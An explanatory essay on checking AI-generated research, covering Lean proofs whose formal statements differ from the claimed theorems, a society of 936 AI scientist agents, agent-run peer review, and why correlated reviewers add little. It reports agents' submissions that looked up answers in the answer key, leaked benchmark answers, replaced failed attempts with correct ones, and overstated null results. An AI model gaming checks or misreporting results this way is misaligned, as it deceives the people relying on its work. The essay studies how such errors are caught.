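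People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only n = 4, a case Fermat proved himself, a proof could pass every check without establishing the theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because Lean's main library already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it carefully. Other statements are harder to vet. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Checking the formal statement would require reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have done so carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, since a chance error in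 the definitions would probably make such an exact list false, but it protects less well against an error that happens to make the theorem easier.

Sometimes the formal statement clearly differs from the advertised one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and in his Xena post Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily be misled. Torres (2026), in *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked*, describes a similar gap in a November paper on matrix multiplication. The paper's theorem covers calculations that use division, but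 its Lean proof covers only those that don't.

A correct Lean proof can also leave a mistake in the written argument undetected. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user's proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would not learn that their own reasoning was wrong.

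Bastounis and colleagues found larger differences of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the written proof claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They claim only that the Lean proof can't show the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong. The theorem stands either way, but someone who wants to build on the written argument needs to know whether its intermediate steps hold, and Lean has not checked those.

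Relying on Lean also does not give anyone the understanding an owner would have. A mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) believes results that Lean has verified but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". People have only begun to understand the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide, still reduces the theorem to 13 hypotheses it does not prove outright.

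### When results arrive faster than reviews

Most research has no checker as strict as Lean, so groups of agents rely on reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic, access to the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

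Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They argue that publishing depends on authors checking their own work before anyone else does. When authors produce more than they can check, that first look is missing, and "no amount of second looks replaces it". Their argument is close to the one for ownership, although they deliberately worked without an owner. Their results don't yet show whether outside checking can replace one, because nobody knows how many errors the agents' reviews missed.

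Outside reviewers can catch some errors quickly. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that a person had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

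A reviewer can also know something that the researchers don't. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that searched for an open mathematical problem and tried to improve on the best known answer. It took 215 as the record, but other people's agents had already raised the public record from 216 to 223. An audit found that the search would have beaten 215 only by rediscovering a published solution. The audit only had to compare the agent's work with what others had published, so it didn't require knowing how the agent had conducted the search.

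### A society of 936 agents

Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues observed agents checking one another's work on a much larger scale in *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026). Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 agents in 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies with code and data. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used fairly small language models, so agents could check the results by running code.

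The agents were willing to correct themselves. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 announced mistakes in their own work before publishing it, making 32 corrections in all. Only 22.6% of the 936 studies reported that the evidence supported their main hypothesis. These numbers don't measure how many mistakes remained, but they are evidence against the idea that agents always defend their first guess.

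Some agents audited other agents' headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents reported their numbers honestly. But the false result in the data-ordering project would pass the same audit, because the saved output contains the same score for both models.

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal in which agents served as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text. They identified the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half of all drafts were faulty, the referees' objection would raise the probability that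 a draft was faulty only from 50% to 52%.

Reading the code worked much better. When an outage stopped the referees, the editor looked at the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

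A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Testing the major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and testing the minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The text-only referees had often raised the right objection, but nobody could tell which objections mattered until an agent tested them. The scripts need checking too, because a script can test something slightly different from the criticism, as a Lean statement can differ from the intended theorem.

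The society does not show that checking can replace ownership. The agent that withdrew the leaky study had written it, and the 20 agents that corrected claims were correcting their own. There were as many studies as agents, so most studies probably had an agent that could act on a warning. In a pipeline of specialists, the same warning would help only if it reached an agent with the authority to withdraw or change the claim.

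### Correct numbers, wrong conclusions

The agents were less reliable at interpreting results. According to Maier, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the test was to detect a real effect.

For example, suppose the data-ordering hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.60 and the evaluation script works perfectly, but the experiment is small. It detects a real gain only 30% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. The probability of a null result is 0.80, the sum of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 for the case where the hypothesis is true and 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the case where it is false. A null result should lower the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.42 / 0.80, or about 0.53. An agent that writes "ordering has no effect" claims far more than its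 evidence supports, even though every number in its paper is correct.

An outsider can catch this error without knowing the project's history, because the paper usually contains the sample size and the claim. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. But the reviewer needs to know how large an effect would matter, which depends on why the researchers ran the test. A 1% gain might be worthless to someone building a product and important to someone testing a theory of how models learn.

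Agents also mistook faults in their equipment for discoveries. In one case, they sent a service too many requests, received thousands of error messages, and plotted these as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A reviewer could recognise the error messages at once in the raw output, but the chart alone would look like a dramatic finding.

Ahmad and colleagues also compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar papers by people. AI judges gave the agents' work higher marks for rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence, but lower marks for novelty, as Times Higher Education reported in *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026). These marks deserve some suspicion because the judges read only the text, and in a separate check, all 21 text-only judge set-ups the researchers tried failed a simple test using text with scrambled words.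 The agents' higher marks also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating studies.

A comparison of agents' studies with human papers on continual learning (how models learn new things without forgetting old ones) is more relevant to revision. Only 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem. They completed the part of the revision loop that shows an idea is inadequate, but didn't replace the idea with a better one. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, though, because the human papers had all been selected by major conferences, which favour new methods that work.

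### Why nine reviewers may count as two

Adding more reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose n reviewers each score a paper, their errors are equally large, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they all make exactly the same error. The average of their scores is then as accurate as the average from this number of independent reviewers:

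n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula for m comes from the variance of an average. If each reviewer's error has variance σ², the average of n reviewers' errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average for m independent reviewers has variance σ²/m, and setting the two variances equal gives m.

| Number of reviewers | Worth, if r = 0 | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
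| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

When reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.44, nine reviewers are worth about two independent ones. A hundred are worth hardly more, because the value can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, or about 2.3 independent reviewers. Adding one reviewer whose errors are unrelated to those of the first nine would help more than adding 91 more like them.

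The formula is exact for averages, but code review usually depends on whether at least one reviewer notices a bug. Suppose a model can never see 23% of bugs and each copy finds 78% of the rest. Each copy then catches 60% of all bugs, and the correlation between copies is about 0.45. Nine equally accurate but independent reviewers would together miss about one bug in 4,000, while nine copies, or even a thousand, would miss 23%. Adding one outside reviewer who also catches 60% of bugs, but has unrelated blind spots, would reduce the missed share from 23% to about 9%.

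According to Maier, the society's agents shared blind spots because many used the same model families. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording their opinions before they see one another's. The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, asks two or three other models to find faults in a promising argument, but does not treat their agreement as "a vote that settles the matter". Their objections are still useful because a person can check each one directly, however many models raised it.

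Giving copies of one model opposing roles seems to help only a little. In *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026), one copy looked for support for claims from the scientific literature and another attacked them. They marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% when both had similar instructions. But a single critic working alone marked 20.1%. The experiment had no answer key, so these figures don't show whether the contested claims were wrong.

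Giving an agent the separate role of reviewer doesn't necessarily remove the assumptions it shares with the other agents. Torres describes a protein-design team in which one agent coordinated, another did the work and a third reviewed it. The reviewer helped, but shared assumptions meant it could not guarantee correct results. Independent evidence, like the second detector's records in the OPERA case, probably protects against this problem better than a reviewer with a different personality.

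Sharing results can make reviewers and researchers more alike. In controlled trials within the society, agents that saw one another's scores converged on an early leader and explored less. Zollman's simulated scientists also did badly when they all reacted to the same unlucky results.

### A laboratory that rebuilt the experiment

A reviewer who runs the author's code still depends on the author's choices, so repeating the experiment from the beginning is a stronger check. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of about 10,000 agents in which lead researchers compete for computing time. Some are sceptics, who propose to replicate or refute other agents' results and never exchange messages with the agents they check.

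One laboratory reported a small gain from growing a language model out of a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. It wrote that it could not say whether the computing used to train the small model should count against the gain. A second laboratory, which had no part in the original work, rebuilt the whole process and counted that computing against the grown model. It found an advantage more than twice as large as the original, equivalent to about 30% less computing for the same quality.

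The rebuild did not simply confirm the first result, because the laboratory used newly assembled training text and its ordinary model scored quite differently from the one in the earlier paper. The laboratory therefore compared the grown model only with its own ordinary model. Several other laboratories tested the same claim without communicating and didn't all reach the same answer. Asaria and colleagues report that the society remains split and its human governor has invited proposals to settle the question.

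This disagreement is useful, like one between teams that wrote separate scripts, but somebody still has to work out why the answers differ. The first laboratory had written down a doubt about its result, which led to the rebuild, so the outsiders knew what to test partly because the original researchers understood its weakness. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with other ways of organising the same agents and computing power.

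*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) uses a version of this check that needs fewer resources. A reviewer from another model family reruns the study from its records, and the original agent then revises its paper. The agent keeps its research question, so this design combines outside checking with ownership.

### Knowing what the test was for

The data-ordering project shows how much the type of check matters. Its faulty script loads the shuffled model twice, so the paper reports no gain even though ordering helps.

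| Outside check | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| A referee reads the paper | May object that it overstates a null result, but cannot see the bug |
| An auditor recomputes the scores from the saved output | Gets the same scores, and passes the paper unless the matching digits stand out |
| A reviewer reads or runs the script | Can discover that it loads the same model twice |
| Another laboratory writes its own script | Probably finds a gain, so the two laboratories have a disagreement to explain |

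The outsiders don't need to know why the team became interested in data ordering. If reviewers have the code and can reopen the conclusion, the project can recover from this bug without an owner.

Suppose the script works. The team formed its hypothesis because someone noticed that small models learn erratically at the start of training and thought easy text would steady them. But the planning agent receives only the sentence "easy text first helps a small model learn". It compares the two models after a long training run, when the shuffled model has already caught up. The code and scores are correct, and a laboratory that repeats the experiment gets the same null result. All four checks pass, but the group drops a true hypothesis.

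Someone who knew the reason for the test would see that it measured the models too late. An outsider could see this if the record included the sentence "we expect the gain early in training". An orchestrator could see it only if the reason was still in its context, although central checking did reduce overlooked information in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

The same problem arises when a Lean statement differs from the intended theorem. Mathematicians could certify the Riemann proof in a day partly because experts had already agreed on the formal statement. A research group can also agree in advance on what its first test should measure. But unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which has stayed the same since 1859, a research hypothesis may change after any experiment. After each change, someone has to decide what the new version means and which old tests still apply.
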